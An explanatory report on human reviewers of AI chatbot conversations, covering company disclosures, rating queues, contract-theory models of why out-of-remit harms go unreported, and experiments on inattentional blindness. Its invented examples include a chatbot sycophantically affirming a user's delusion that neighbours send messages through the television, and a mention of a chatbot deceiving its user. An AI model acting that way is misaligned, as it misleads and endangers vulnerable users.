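# How contract terms limit what human reviewers of deployed AI report

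## Who reads AI conversations and what they are hired to check

Companies that run AI chatbots and voice assistants pay people to read or listen to some of users' exchanges with these systems. These reviewers judge each exchange against a list of questions that someone else wrote, such as whether the reply answered the request or whether the user broke the rules of the service. Many of them work for vendors, outside firms that hire reviewers on behalf of an AI or platform company. A reviewer's remit is what the contract and instructions require them to judge.

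Companies used human reviewers for voice assistants before they did for chatbots. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, notes that the Guardian reported in 2019 that Apple contractors regularly heard extremely sensitive recordings of people using Siri. Apple had "no specific procedures to deal with sensitive recordings" at the time. Bloomberg reported that thousands of Amazon employees and contractors around the world reviewed and transcribed clips from Alexa.

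Reviewers hired to check one thing sometimes come across something else, and the missing procedures at Apple are an early example of this problem. Someone rating the tone of a reply may read a threat against a named person, or see the chatbot tell a user something false and dangerous. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often reviewers notice and report such things. How their work is organized is better documented, though mostly by journalists and the companies themselves.

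### Raters, policy reviewers and investigators

Raters score replies so that a company can improve its model. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to real prompts, sometimes with access to the whole conversation. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, its raters assess whether Gemini's replies were "low-quality, inaccurate, or harmful" and suggest better ones. Some reviewers have much narrower tasks. In its privacy notice for the Quest headset, Meta (2025) gives the example of a reviewer who checks whether the headset played the next song after the user said "Hey Meta, next song".

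Policy reviewers decide whether a user broke the company's usage rules. They mostly see material that software has already flagged as suspicious. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes reviewers who look at a flagged conversation together with the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the case, find a violation (which can lead to the user losing their account), or escalate it to someone with more authority or expertise.

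At OpenAI, investigators review only the few cases with signs of serious real-world harm. They assess the level of risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

Companies commonly outsource the rating. OpenAI uses contractors, Google draws raters from service providers, and Meta hires chat reviewers through Alignerr and Outlier, two platforms that recruit human reviewers for AI work. Platform companies have outsourced policy enforcement too. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* recounts that the Kenyan operation of the vendor Sama employed moderators for Facebook between 2019 and 2023. It is less clear whether chatbot companies also outsource enforcement. OpenAI calls its policy reviewers "trained personnel"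 and does not say who employs them, but it says it may send portions of content to service providers for "data annotation and safety purposes", so vendors seem to do at least some of the safety work.

Investigation is the job most likely to stay in-house, and the teams may be very small. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has millions of ChatGPT messages to search and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

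### What the companies tell users

All four large companies disclose in some form that people may read conversations, but some make this much easier to find out than others.

OpenAI states on a help page about consumer data that a limited number of its staff and "trusted service providers" may view user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. A separate page, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, covers the use of chats for training but does not mention human readers. The news site 404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that humans might read their chats. OpenAI did not answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026).

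Google is the most explicit. In its notice, it warns users not to enter anything confidential that they would not want a reviewer to see, and it mentions the service providers in the same passage. Users can switch off a setting to keep future chats out of review meant to improve the product, but they cannot opt out of review meant to protect Google, its users and the public. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity.

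Anthropic reads chats for model improvement only where the user allows it. The company writes in *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* that it separates the text from the user's ID before any review and gives access to a small number of personnel involved in model training. It does not say there whether any of them work for vendors. Conversations flagged by its safety classifiers are an exception, and Anthropic may use them to enforce its policies or for safety research.

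Meta's disclosures about human review are spread across its products. A spokesperson told Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, that the company "may review that data" when people use Meta AI through its smart glasses. The privacy policy for the glasses is a little clearer and allows review by humans or automated systems, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI display glasses reportedly share intimate videos with human moderators*. Developers who build on Meta's Llama models accept "automated or manual (human) review" of whether they comply with the terms, as recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such terms.

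Meta told Smith that it instructs contractors on how to handle personal information they may encounter. So the company anticipates that reviewers will come across things they weren't assigned to look for. But these instructions protect users' data, and a reviewer who comes across a user in danger needs different ones.

### One conversation from selection to score

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him word a message to his former wife. Halfway through he types that if she ignores this one too, he will go round to her house and make her sorry. The chatbot drafts him a friendly message. (The case is invented.)

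His conversation can reach a human reader in two ways. Software may flag it for review. OpenAI uses classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material. If one of these catches the threat, the conversation goes to a policy reviewer, whose job is to look for such threats. If the software misses it, the conversation can still turn up in the sample that the company draws for quality rating. Google describes its sample only as "a subset of chats". A rater who reads the man's words there is quite possibly the only person at the company who ever will, but the rater can't tell whether another team already has the case.

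Google and OpenAI remove identifying information from conversations before raters see them. Google disconnects chats from user accounts before sending them to service providers. OpenAI runs a model called Privacy Filter over the text. Constantin notes that, by OpenAI's own account, this model can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. OpenAI's raters see no username, but they may see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes hints at where the person lives. These steps protect the user's privacy, but they also mean that an alarmed rater can pass on the text without a name, and someone inside the company would have to match it to an account before anyone could act against the user.

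The conversation then joins a queue, a stream of items of one type that goes to reviewers trained for that type. A reviewer assigned to the writing-quality queue may never have seen the company's guidelines on violent threats. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* quotes a Guardian article in which Google's raters complained about working in silos.

By this point, other people have already decided what the reviewer will check. The contract between the AI company and the vendor comes first, and it defines the number, type and price of the ratings the vendor sells. Written guidelines then set the rules for making those ratings. The vendor may write them, or the AI company may, as OpenAI did for its raters. The form on the reviewer's screen presents those rules as boxes to complete.

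Miranda (2026), in *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas*, describes the form that OpenAI's raters fill in. The rater reads the user's prompt and briefly summarizes what the person seems to want. For each of four replies to that prompt, the rater then marks at least three passages, explains what is good or bad about them, and scores the reply from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hardly any room for improvement).

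With the man's conversation, a rater could do all of this conscientiously and never record the threat. The summary would read "wants help with a message to his ex-wife", and the friendliest draft might get a 6. Raters do see what users write, because they have to read a request to summarise it, and the summary box has room to mention the threat. But the summaries go to people who are trying to build a better chatbot, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that the rating project runs entirely apart from the teams that look for threats of harm or self-harm.

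Audits can further narrow what a reviewer checks. An auditor judges some of the same items under the same guidelines, and the reviewer's accuracy score is the share of their decisions that match the auditor's. Vendors often set a target for this score. Correctly spotting a threat does not raise it, and a reviewer who spends ten minutes writing up the threat completes no ratings in that time.

### Conduct by the user and conduct by the model

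Out-of-remit behaviour is conduct that may matter for safety but that the reviewer is not hired to judge. The man's threat is an example from a user. An example from a model would be a chatbot's reply to a woman who says her neighbours are sending her messages through the television. The chatbot agrees that they probably are and offers to help her decode them.

Whether each of these cases falls outside a reviewer's remit depends on the reviewer's job. Raters judge the chatbot's replies, so their form has no place for the man's threat. They may well be asked to score the chatbot's encouragement of the woman's delusion, since OpenAI's raters work on making ChatGPT less sycophantic, among other things. A good rater would give that reply a low score, which may help a later version of the model answer such people better. To help the woman herself, who may still be decoding the evening news, somebody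 would also have to treat her conversation as an incident.

By contrast, OpenAI asks its policy reviewers whether flagged activity breaks its policies or suggests that the user may commit violence, so the man's threat falls within their remit. The woman has broken no rule, so a policy reviewer who opened her conversation because of a stray keyword could dismiss it as harmless and still have done the job correctly. The reviewer could do the same with a conversation in which the chatbot deceived its user. Google's raters are better placed to catch cases like hers, because harmful replies are among the things they are asked to check.

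A company can therefore have both kinds of reviewer read the same conversation and still not learn about something they both noticed.

### The four steps a report must survive

Four things have to happen in sequence for AI behaviour outside a reviewer's remit to have any consequence. First, the reviewer has to notice it, which is harder under time pressure. In the article that Casilli quotes, one Google rater's time per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, and sometimes more.

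Next, the reviewer has to decide that the conversation should be reported. People write about violence in fiction, in history essays and in anger, and OpenAI concedes that the line between benign and harmful uses can be subtle. Then the reviewer has to report it, which requires a channel that the reviewer knows about and thinks is worth the trouble of using. Finally, whoever receives the report has to act on it.

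This example uses invented numbers to show how the steps combine. Suppose 100 conversations contain something serious outside the remit, and reviewers notice it in half of them. They judge 40% of the cases they notice reportable and pass on 30% of the reportable ones. The recipients act on half of those reports.

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03

Of the 100 conversations, reviewers notice the problem in 50, think 20 are worth reporting and report 6, of which 3 lead to action. None of the four rates looks scandalous by itself, but together they leave 97 cases without action.

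The rates at each step multiply, so doubling any one of them only doubles the total. Training that made reviewers notice everything would raise the total from three cases to six. A channel that led reviewers to report every case they thought reportable would raise it to ten. To get close to half, a company would have to double all four rates, which gives 48.

Even the doubling depends on the other steps staying the same, and they may not. If the team that receives reports can deal with only three a month, twelve reports instead of six will still produce three actions, and the extra reports will add to the backlog. This is a realistic worry, because the Pulitzer Center describes a small team that cannot keep up.

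A factor can also be zero. The Next Web reports that the Sama workers who labelled footage from Meta's smart glasses saw people undressing and using the toilet, and that they had no way to flag footage they believed the wearer had captured without consent. The third factor was therefore zero for such reports, at least inside the company, and no amount of attention or good judgement by the workers could have made up for it.

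### Scope, outsourcing and pay

A narrow task, an outside employer and low pay usually occur together in this work, and accounts of it tend to describe them together, but each could affect reporting in its own way. Reviewers with a narrow task might not see a threat as their responsibility. Outsourcing puts a second company between reviewers and the people who could act. Low pay might mean that reviewers leave before they learn what is worth reporting, or that they can't afford to fall behind.

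Low pay, outside employment and a narrow task don't always occur together. OpenAI's raters are outside contractors with a narrow task, but Tech Times UK puts their reported pay at more than $50 an hour, so if they fail to report things, poverty wages are not the reason. Sama's moderators for Facebook also worked for an outside employer and sometimes earned as little as $1.50 an hour, but their job was to find graphic violence, sexual abuse and hate speech. If they let a threat through, a task limited to style or tone can't be the explanation. The clearest test of whether a narrow task alone limits reporting would be a company that gave its own well-paid staff a very narrow form to fill in.

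The distinction also matters for remedies, because raising raters' pay and adding a box to the rating form address different problems. Hiring the raters directly would remove the second company, but they would still spend the day scoring replies from 1 to 7 if the queue and the audit stayed the same.

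## What contract theory predicts about unassigned work

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how agreements shape people's conduct when one side cannot observe or specify everything the other does. Two of its models apply to reviewers: one of a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure, and one of an outside contractor who runs a service for someone else. Economists built them with teachers, builders and prisons in mind, but the models help to separate the effects of pay from those of outsourcing.

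### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) argues that pay affects what people work on as well as how hard they work. It starts from a dispute about paying schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers paid this way may work harder, but they may also neglect what the test leaves out, such as curiosity or good writing.

A reviewer can take the teacher's place. She divides her effort between rating, t₁, and noticing and reporting things outside her remit, t₂. The vendor can measure her rating with some error, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is noise such as an unusually easy batch. It has no measure of t₂. Her pay is

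w = s + αx

where s is a fixed sum and α is the rate for measured work. Her effort costs her C(t₁ + t₂), the money value of her time and tiredness. Only the total matters, because an hour spent on one task is an hour taken from the other. The job is then worth this much to her:

s + αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½rα²σ²

The last term is her risk premium, where r measures how much she dislikes risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. It is the same however she divides her effort, so it doesn't affect that choice.

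Holmström and Milgrom also assume that people will do a certain amount of work without an incentive, and that only work beyond that amount is a burden. If α is zero, the reviewer does that amount. She earns the same however she splits it, so she is willing to split it as her employer asks. If α is positive, an extra hour of rating earns her α and an extra hour of reporting earns nothing, though both are equally tiring. She keeps rating until the burden of another hour offsets α. An hour of reporting would then add the same burden for no pay, so t₂ is zero.

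For example, let her cost be ½(t − 6)², where t is the total hours she works in a day. On flat pay she works six hours, and if the vendor asks her to spend one of them on reporting, she does. If α rises to 2, she works until t − 6 = 2, so she works eight hours and spends them all on rating. The vendor gains three hours of rating and loses its only hour of reporting. Because it doesn't measure reporting, its records would show a clear success.

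Reporting falls all the way to zero because the two tasks are perfect substitutes here. In a more general version, the cost is C(t₁, t₂) and the reviewer gets some fixed satisfaction v from each hour of reporting. She sets the marginal cost of rating equal to α and that of reporting equal to v. Differentiating both conditions with respect to α gives

dt₂/dα = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

The subscripts mark second derivatives. C₁₂ measures how much an extra hour of rating raises the cost of an extra hour of reporting. The denominator is positive as long as the cost function is strictly convex, so the sign of C₁₂ determines whether higher pay for rating increases or reduces reporting. When the tasks compete for time, C₁₂ is positive and higher pay for rating reduces reporting.

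### When stronger pay does no harm

C₁₂ can also be zero or negative. Reviewers who read a conversation closely enough to score it well have already done most of what it takes to notice a threat in it, so the two tasks partly support each other. A bonus for accurate ratings might therefore lead reviewers to notice more threats, while a bonus for fast ratings would lead them to notice fewer. Either way, writing the report takes time away from rating.

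The effect is also weaker for a reviewer who cares about the second task, especially if some cases matter to her much more than others. Holmström and Milgrom discuss something similar, personal business at work, such as private phone calls. Workers pursue it until another minute is worth no more to them than a minute of paid work. A reviewer who treats reporting this way would give up the doubtful cases first as her rate of pay rose, but she would still report the man who threatens to go round to his former wife's house, however high the rate.

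The problem should disappear under flat pay, but few people work without any incentive. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his 2016 Nobel lecture in economics, Holmström (2018) points out that hopes of promotion and approval distort effort in much the same way as bonuses do. A reviewer on a fixed hourly wage still has a positive α if she will lose her place when her accuracy score drops.

A company that wanted reports could lower α on purpose. If the reviewer doesn't mind risk, the best rate in the model is

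α = B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of an extra hour of rating and of reporting, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of reporting that an extra hour of rating displaces. Say an hour of rating is worth $60, an hour of reporting is worth $80, and each extra hour of rating displaces half an hour of reporting. The best rate is then $60 − $40 = $20. An employer that puts no value on reports would pay the full $60. So the model doesn't imply that every company should pay reviewers a flat wage. Holmström and Milgrom derive that result for tasks that compete fully for the worker's time, when the unmeasured one is essential to the employer. Whether AI companies regard stray reports from raters as essential is doubtful, given that they seldom seem to ask for them.

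Another remedy in the model is to split the job, giving one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and a colleague the rest, with weak ones. Holmström and Milgrom concede that employers can't always separate tasks. In review work, a colleague assigned to look for trouble would have to read the same conversation the rater had already read.

### A contractor who keeps the savings

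The discussion so far has assumed that the reviewer has one employer. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) ask what changes when a government pays a contractor to run a service instead of using its own staff. In their model, the contract covers a basic service but cannot anticipate every situation. The manager can look for ways to improve the service and for ways to cut its cost, which usually make it somewhat worse. The two arrangements differ in who has the right to approve these changes.

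Effort e spent on cutting costs saves c(e) and reduces quality by b(e). For the two sides together, the right amount of effort is where

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

so that the last dollar of effort brings in one dollar of savings after subtracting the lost quality. A contractor keeps the savings and doesn't bear the loss of quality, so it continues until c′(e) = 1, which is too far. A manager on the government's staff needs permission from a superior who does care about quality. They bargain over what remains after the loss, and the manager gets half of it at best, so in-house managers cut too little.

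Suppose a vendor could save $50,000 a year by training its raters only on the rating form. The change would take $10,000 of managers' time and lose reports worth $45,000 to the client. The vendor would gain $40,000 and so make the change, although the two companies together would be $5,000 worse off. An in-house manager wouldn't make it, because the savings exceed the value of the lost reports by only $5,000, and the manager could hope for at most half of that in return for $10,000 of time.

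But in-house managers would also pass up some good ideas. If the lost reports were worth only $32,000, the change would leave the two sides $8,000 better off, but the manager's share would be at most $9,000, less than the $10,000 of effort. Contractors also have at least as much reason as in-house managers to look for quality improvements, because they can negotiate a higher price for them.

Hart and colleagues favour using contractors where cutting costs does little damage, as in rubbish collection, or where the buyer can specify quality in advance, as with weapons that must pass performance tests. An AI company could likewise specify some reporting in the contract, for instance by requiring reviewers to forward any threat against a named person and paying them for the time it takes. But it could not list every danger in advance, so someone would still have to judge unforeseen cases.

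One of their examples is ESMOR, a private company that ran a detention centre in New Jersey for the US immigration service. It won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. A riot broke out at the centre in June 1995. According to the immigration service's report on the riot, ESMOR had told its guards not to share information with the government officials who worked on the premises. The company had also encouraged the service to reassign an officer who complained about the centre months earlier. This is only one detention centre, and ESMOR broke its contract in some respects, so the case involves poor enforcement as well as gaps in the contract. It still shows that a contractor can have a reason to stop reports as well as a reason not to pay for them.

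*Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* disputes the assumption that in-house managers are easier to replace than contractors. It attributes in-house managers' weaker incentives to their lack of control and softer budgets instead. Under either explanation, they have less reason than contractors to cut costs, which is what matters for reviewers.

### Payment by the item and by the hour

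How strongly the model applies to a vendor depends on how the client pays the vendor. Suppose an AI company pays 40 cents per rating and a reviewer completes 50 ratings an hour, earning the vendor $20 an hour. A ten-minute report takes the time of about eight ratings, so the vendor loses a little over $3. If 1,000 reviewers each write one report a week, the vendor loses roughly $170,000 a year. It can pass the loss on to its reviewers by paying them per item too.

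If the client pays $20 an hour instead, the vendor can bill the ten minutes like any others and has no direct reason to discourage reports. It can still save money by hiring less experienced people or cutting their training. A target for items per hour would bring back most of the pressure created by paying per item.

Hart and colleagues mostly assume that the government acts in the interest of society, so the loss of quality counts in full when an in-house manager asks for permission to cut costs. An AI company differs because a missed threat harms the man's former wife far more than it harms the company whose chatbot he used. Suppose the company bears only $9,000 of the $45,000 loss in the first example. Its own manager could then bargain over $41,000 and get up to half, well above the $10,000 of effort required, so the manager would cut the training. Hiring reviewers directly would make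 managers take account of the company's losses, but they might still give little weight to other people's.

### When a ten-minute report pays

The same method applies to the individual reviewer's decision. In this invented case, a reviewer must judge 400 items in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds, so a ten-minute report takes as long as judging about eight items. Suppose she loses the equivalent of 20 items if the team that receives the report rejects it, because the vendor treats the time as wasted or marks down her score. Let p be the chance that the team upholds the report.

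With no reward, her expected gain is −8 − 20(1 − p). This is negative even when she is certain to be right, so reporting never pays. If an upheld report earns her 100 items, it pays when

100p > 8 + 20(1 − p)

which means that p must be above about 0.23. For a time cost k, a penalty F and a reward R, the general rule is that reporting pays when p exceeds (k + F)/(R + F).

Dropping the penalty for rejected reports helps more here than paying for the time. Without the penalty, the threshold falls from 0.23 to 0.08. If the vendor pays for the ten minutes, for example through a billing code for reports, but still counts rejected reports against the reviewer, the threshold falls only to 0.17.

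In the formula, p is the chance that the recipients agree with the reviewer. This may be lower than the chance that the danger is real. A reviewer could be almost sure that a man means what he wrote and still expect a busy team to dismiss her report. After a few rejections, she may lower her estimate of p for every later case, including the clear ones.

### When reports cost too little

If reviewers are paid for the time they spend reporting, face no penalty and get any reward, reporting is worthwhile for them at almost any probability p that a conversation is serious. It may also give them a welcome break from the queue. Suppose that in one day 1,000 reviewers together see 100 conversations with an even chance of being serious, 1,000 with a one-in-ten chance, and 10,000 with a one-in-a-hundred chance. The team that receives their reports can read 500 a day and has to choose them at random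 because they all look alike.

| Reviewers report when p is above | Reports | Serious cases reported | Serious cases the team finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.08 | 1,100 | 150 | about 68 |
| 0 | 11,100 | 250 | about 11 |

Reviewers report five times as many serious cases at the lowest threshold as at the highest, but the team finds fewer than a quarter as many. If each report takes ten minutes, the 11,100 reports would also take up nearly a quarter of the reviewers' total working time.

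*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) formally models this problem for banks, which must report suspicious transactions to the authorities. The government fines banks for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting innocent customers. When the fines are high enough, banks report everything, and the authorities learn nothing from a report. Takáts notes that in the United States, fines and reports went up while prosecutions for money laundering went down.

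Unlike banks, reviewers rarely face a fine for keeping quiet, but each weak report they send likewise makes recipients less likely to read a strong one. Takáts suggests lower fines and perhaps a fee for each report, so that banks take this effect into account. By that reasoning, a small penalty for rejected reports has a purpose, though a penalty of 20 items may be too much.

Pushing for more reports may not always produce a flood. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led to more reports, and the increase was not limited to poor ones. But banks have compliance staff to judge such cases, and a rater with 72 seconds per conversation has no such help.

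More informative reports would also help. In Takáts's model, a short report cannot convey how suspicious the bank is. A reviewer could attach the conversation and give her own estimate of p. If reviewers gave honest estimates, the team in the example could read the most worrying reports first and find about 90 serious cases, more than at any of the three thresholds above. Rewarding reviewers for upheld reports would tempt them to exaggerate, and some penalty would then be useful again.

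### Conscience, norms and reputation

The models can also account for people who don't need a bonus to report a man who is threatening his former wife. In the example, a reward of 100 items is worth two hours of work. A reviewer who would gladly give up two hours' pay to have a real threat dealt with will behave as if the vendor had offered her the bonus, and will report when p is above 0.23. Many people would probably give up more than that. If the reviewer thinks only half of upheld reports lead to any action, her expected satisfaction halves and the threshold rises to 0.4.

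In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak find that organisations whose staff believe in the mission have less need of strong financial incentives. This depends on a match between the aims of worker and employer. A rater may care a great deal about the people whose chats she reads and very little about making a chatbot more agreeable. She will then report for the users' sake, and the vendor may regard this as time taken from the job.

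Colleagues help to enforce professional norms and to settle which cases they cover. Holmström and Milgrom rely on something like these norms when they assume that teachers will teach some higher-level thinking without being paid for it. Nurses and teachers learn during training what to report and to whom. Rating chatbot replies is too new to have much of a professional tradition, and people who do it at home through an online platform may have no colleagues to ask.

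Goodwill also depends on how reviewers feel they have been treated. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) distinguishes between work that meets the letter of a contract and work that meets its spirit. In their model, people readily provide the second kind until they feel short-changed, and then they do only what the contract requires. They compare what they get with the best outcome the contract allowed, so a reviewer who was promised between $15 and $25 an hour and gets $15 will withhold more than one who agreed to $15 from the start. Hart and Moore assume that the extra effort is almost no burden, which fits a ten-minute report on paid time much better than one that means completing eight fewer items. They also acknowledged that no single experiment supported their exact assumptions.

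Reputation is a less reliable incentive than it seems. A vendor that wants its contract renewed has reason to please the client, and a client with several vendors can switch to another if one does badly, but only if the client finds out. A threat that nobody reports does not appear in the vendor's figures, while slow ratings and rejected reports appear at once. A vendor that protects its reputation may therefore discourage borderline reports.

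Holmström expects career hopes to have more effect inside firms than in markets, because employees usually know whom they need to impress. A contract reviewer on a three-month project may never learn who at the AI company would have been grateful for a report.

### Predictions that could be tested

A vendor could test the multitask model by adding known problem cases to the queue without telling reviewers and counting how many they report. It would randomly assign reviewers to be paid per item or per hour, with no speed target for the hourly group. Half of each group would also get an extra sentence in their instructions asking them to report anything alarming. If reporting competes with assigned work for time, the sentence should increase reporting a lot in the hourly group and only a little in the per-item group. A large increase in both groups would suggest that reviewers had mainly lacked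 permission to report.

Paying reviewers separate bonuses for speed and accuracy would test whether rating and noticing problems support each other. A speed bonus should reduce reports. An accuracy bonus might increase them if auditors reward careful reading, but if auditors check only the boxes on the form, the accuracy bonus may have no effect.

The outsourcing model is harder to test, because companies don't usually assign work to vendors at random. A researcher could still compare in-house and vendor teams that use the same form and have the same pay and targets. The model predicts that the teams will differ in things managers control, such as hours of training and whether reviewers may stop the clock to write a report. These differences should shrink once the client pays for reports under the contract.

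Changing the penalty for rejected reports would test the threshold example. With a lower penalty, reviewers should send more reports and recipients should uphold a smaller share of them. If the number of reports rose and the share upheld stayed the same, that would mean the old penalty had been deterring good reports as well as bad ones.

All these models assume that silence is a choice, even if reviewers only choose to read less carefully. An experimenter could test this assumption by paying reviewers for their time, promising a generous reward for every planted case they report, and removing any penalty. If some reviewers still missed a plain threat in a conversation they had just rated, lack of money would not be the reason.

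## Experiments on noticing and reporting what one was not asked to find

Reviewers must notice something before they can choose to keep quiet about it. Psychologists have studied how often people miss things in plain view, mostly using videos and medical scans, and economists have tested whether workers neglect work they aren't paid for. Most of these experiments concern noticing, the first of the four steps. A few also concern deciding and reporting, but none follows a report to the person who would have to act on it.

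### A gorilla among basketball players

Inattentional blindness is the failure to see something fully visible but unexpected while attending to a task. *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999), which reports the best-known experiment, analysed the answers of 192 people, nearly all students, who had watched a 75-second video. Two teams of three, one in white shirts and one in black, passed basketballs, and each viewer counted one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit took five seconds to walk through the group of players.

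Afterwards, 46% of the viewers did not report her. Even when all the actors were filmed together, so that the scene looked natural, a third missed her. Of the viewers who kept a single count, 64% noticed her, compared with 45% of those who kept separate counts of bounced and thrown passes. Counting accuracy had little to do with whether viewers noticed her.

If reading works the same way, a longer rating form should make reviewers less likely to notice other things. OpenAI's raters mark passages and score replies, so their task is more like the double count. In earlier experiments that Simons and Chabris describe, people who watched a similar video without a task always noticed the woman with the umbrella.

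Whether people noticed the gorilla also depended on what they were attending to. The gorilla suit was black, and 58% of those following the black team noticed it, compared with 27% of those following the white team. By analogy, a rater checking replies for harmful content may be more likely to notice a user's threat than one checking the formatting of replies.

### What radiologists miss

Radiologists resemble reviewers more closely than students do, because their job is to look through similar material all day. If anything, they should be better at noticing and reporting what they were not asked to find. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, their training covers incidental findings, which are problems other than the one they are looking for, and reporting these is normally part of the job.

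In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules (small abnormal growths). The last set also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 missed it, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review of 14 papers. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. So a record that a threat was on a reviewer's screen for two minutes would not prove that the reviewer noticed it.

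Radiologists have no reason to expect a gorilla in a lung scan, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with signs of disease. Fifty radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. 66% failed to report the mass, and 30% failed to report the lymph nodes. In a second study, 30 radiologists first received a list of possible findings that included both. Only 3% then missed the mass, and 10% missed the lymph nodes.

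Of these experiments, this comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of a narrow remit, because the profession and the abnormalities stayed the same while the list grew. Hults and colleagues left the second study out of their review because people who know what might appear are no longer being tested for blindness to the unexpected. An AI company would add a box for threats to the form precisely to change reviewers' expectations in this way. But the list worked by naming the problems in advance, so the result can't show how well reviewers would do with an open question or with a danger nobody had listed.

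Hults and colleagues also describe a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion missed them in an average of 4.5 patients. *Missed and Detected Incidental Breast Cancers on Contrast Enhanced Chest CT* reports that radiologists in ordinary practice had missed 64.3% of 84 breast cancers visible on chest scans. Three radiologists who knew about the cancers reread the scans with 81% to 90% accuracy, though that knowledge gave them an advantage no reviewer has.

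Narrowing a task may not always make people miss more. In one experiment, researchers told 37 doctors that the patients whose abdominal scans they were reading were donating either a liver or a kidney. The doctors found 44% of the abnormalities on average, and did not find significantly more in the organ the researchers had mentioned. However, a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference, and mentioning an organ is a weaker instruction than telling someone to search for one thing.

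Expertise does not reliably help people notice what they were not asked to find. Among people who watched a video of a simulated operation, 38 of 46 medical students noticed the patient's head moving, but only 13 of 31 anaesthesiologists did. But experienced police officers were more likely than trainees to notice a gun on a car's dashboard. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 38 articles in which tests of cognitive ability hardly predicted who would notice something unexpected. More conscientious airport screeners did miss fewer of the items they were searching for. Careful hiring might therefore help reviewers find threats once the form lists them, but it may do little to help them notice problems the form leaves out.

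### Seen but not mentioned

Most studies of inattentional blindness rely on people's own statements that they noticed nothing. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) tested these statements in five experiments with more than 25,000 people. In the first, participants judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared beside the cross, and 28.6% said afterwards that they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told participants about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of those who said they had noticed nothing, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is the result we would expect if about 27% of them knew the side and the rest guessed.

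Some participants in the later experiments saw no extra object but answered the same question. This made it possible to separate how well people could detect the object from how willing they were to say so. In the fifth experiment, a coloured shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges. About 71% of those shown the shape said they had noticed something (H), and so did about 7.3% of those shown nothing (F), after a small statistical correction. Signal detection theory, the standard method for separating the two, gives

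d′ = z(H) − z(F) ≈ 2.0

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] ≈ 0.45

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution. d′ measures sensitivity, and a positive c means that people lean towards answering no. With the same sensitivity and no lean, about 84% would have reported the shape when it was there, and 16% would have reported one when it wasn't.

Nartker and colleagues suggest that this caution may arise because people doubt what they saw or worry that mentioning it will make them look inattentive. A reviewer with a target for items per hour could easily have the same worry. Some apparent failures to notice may therefore be failures at the second and third steps, where pay and penalties can change what people do.

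That part may be small, however. In the fifth experiment, people who denied seeing the shape had a d′ of only 0.12 for its colour and 0.23 for its form. If they answered without bias, they would be right about 52% and 55% of the time. The analysis also pools one answer from each person, so it can't show which of them saw something. A faint impression of a colour is also far less than someone would need to report that a man has threatened his former wife.

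### When the thing to find is rare

People are also more likely to miss things they are looking for when those things are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people doing an artificial baggage-screening task missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

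When targets are rare, people become less ready to say they see one, stop searching sooner and look at fewer objects, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. In a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

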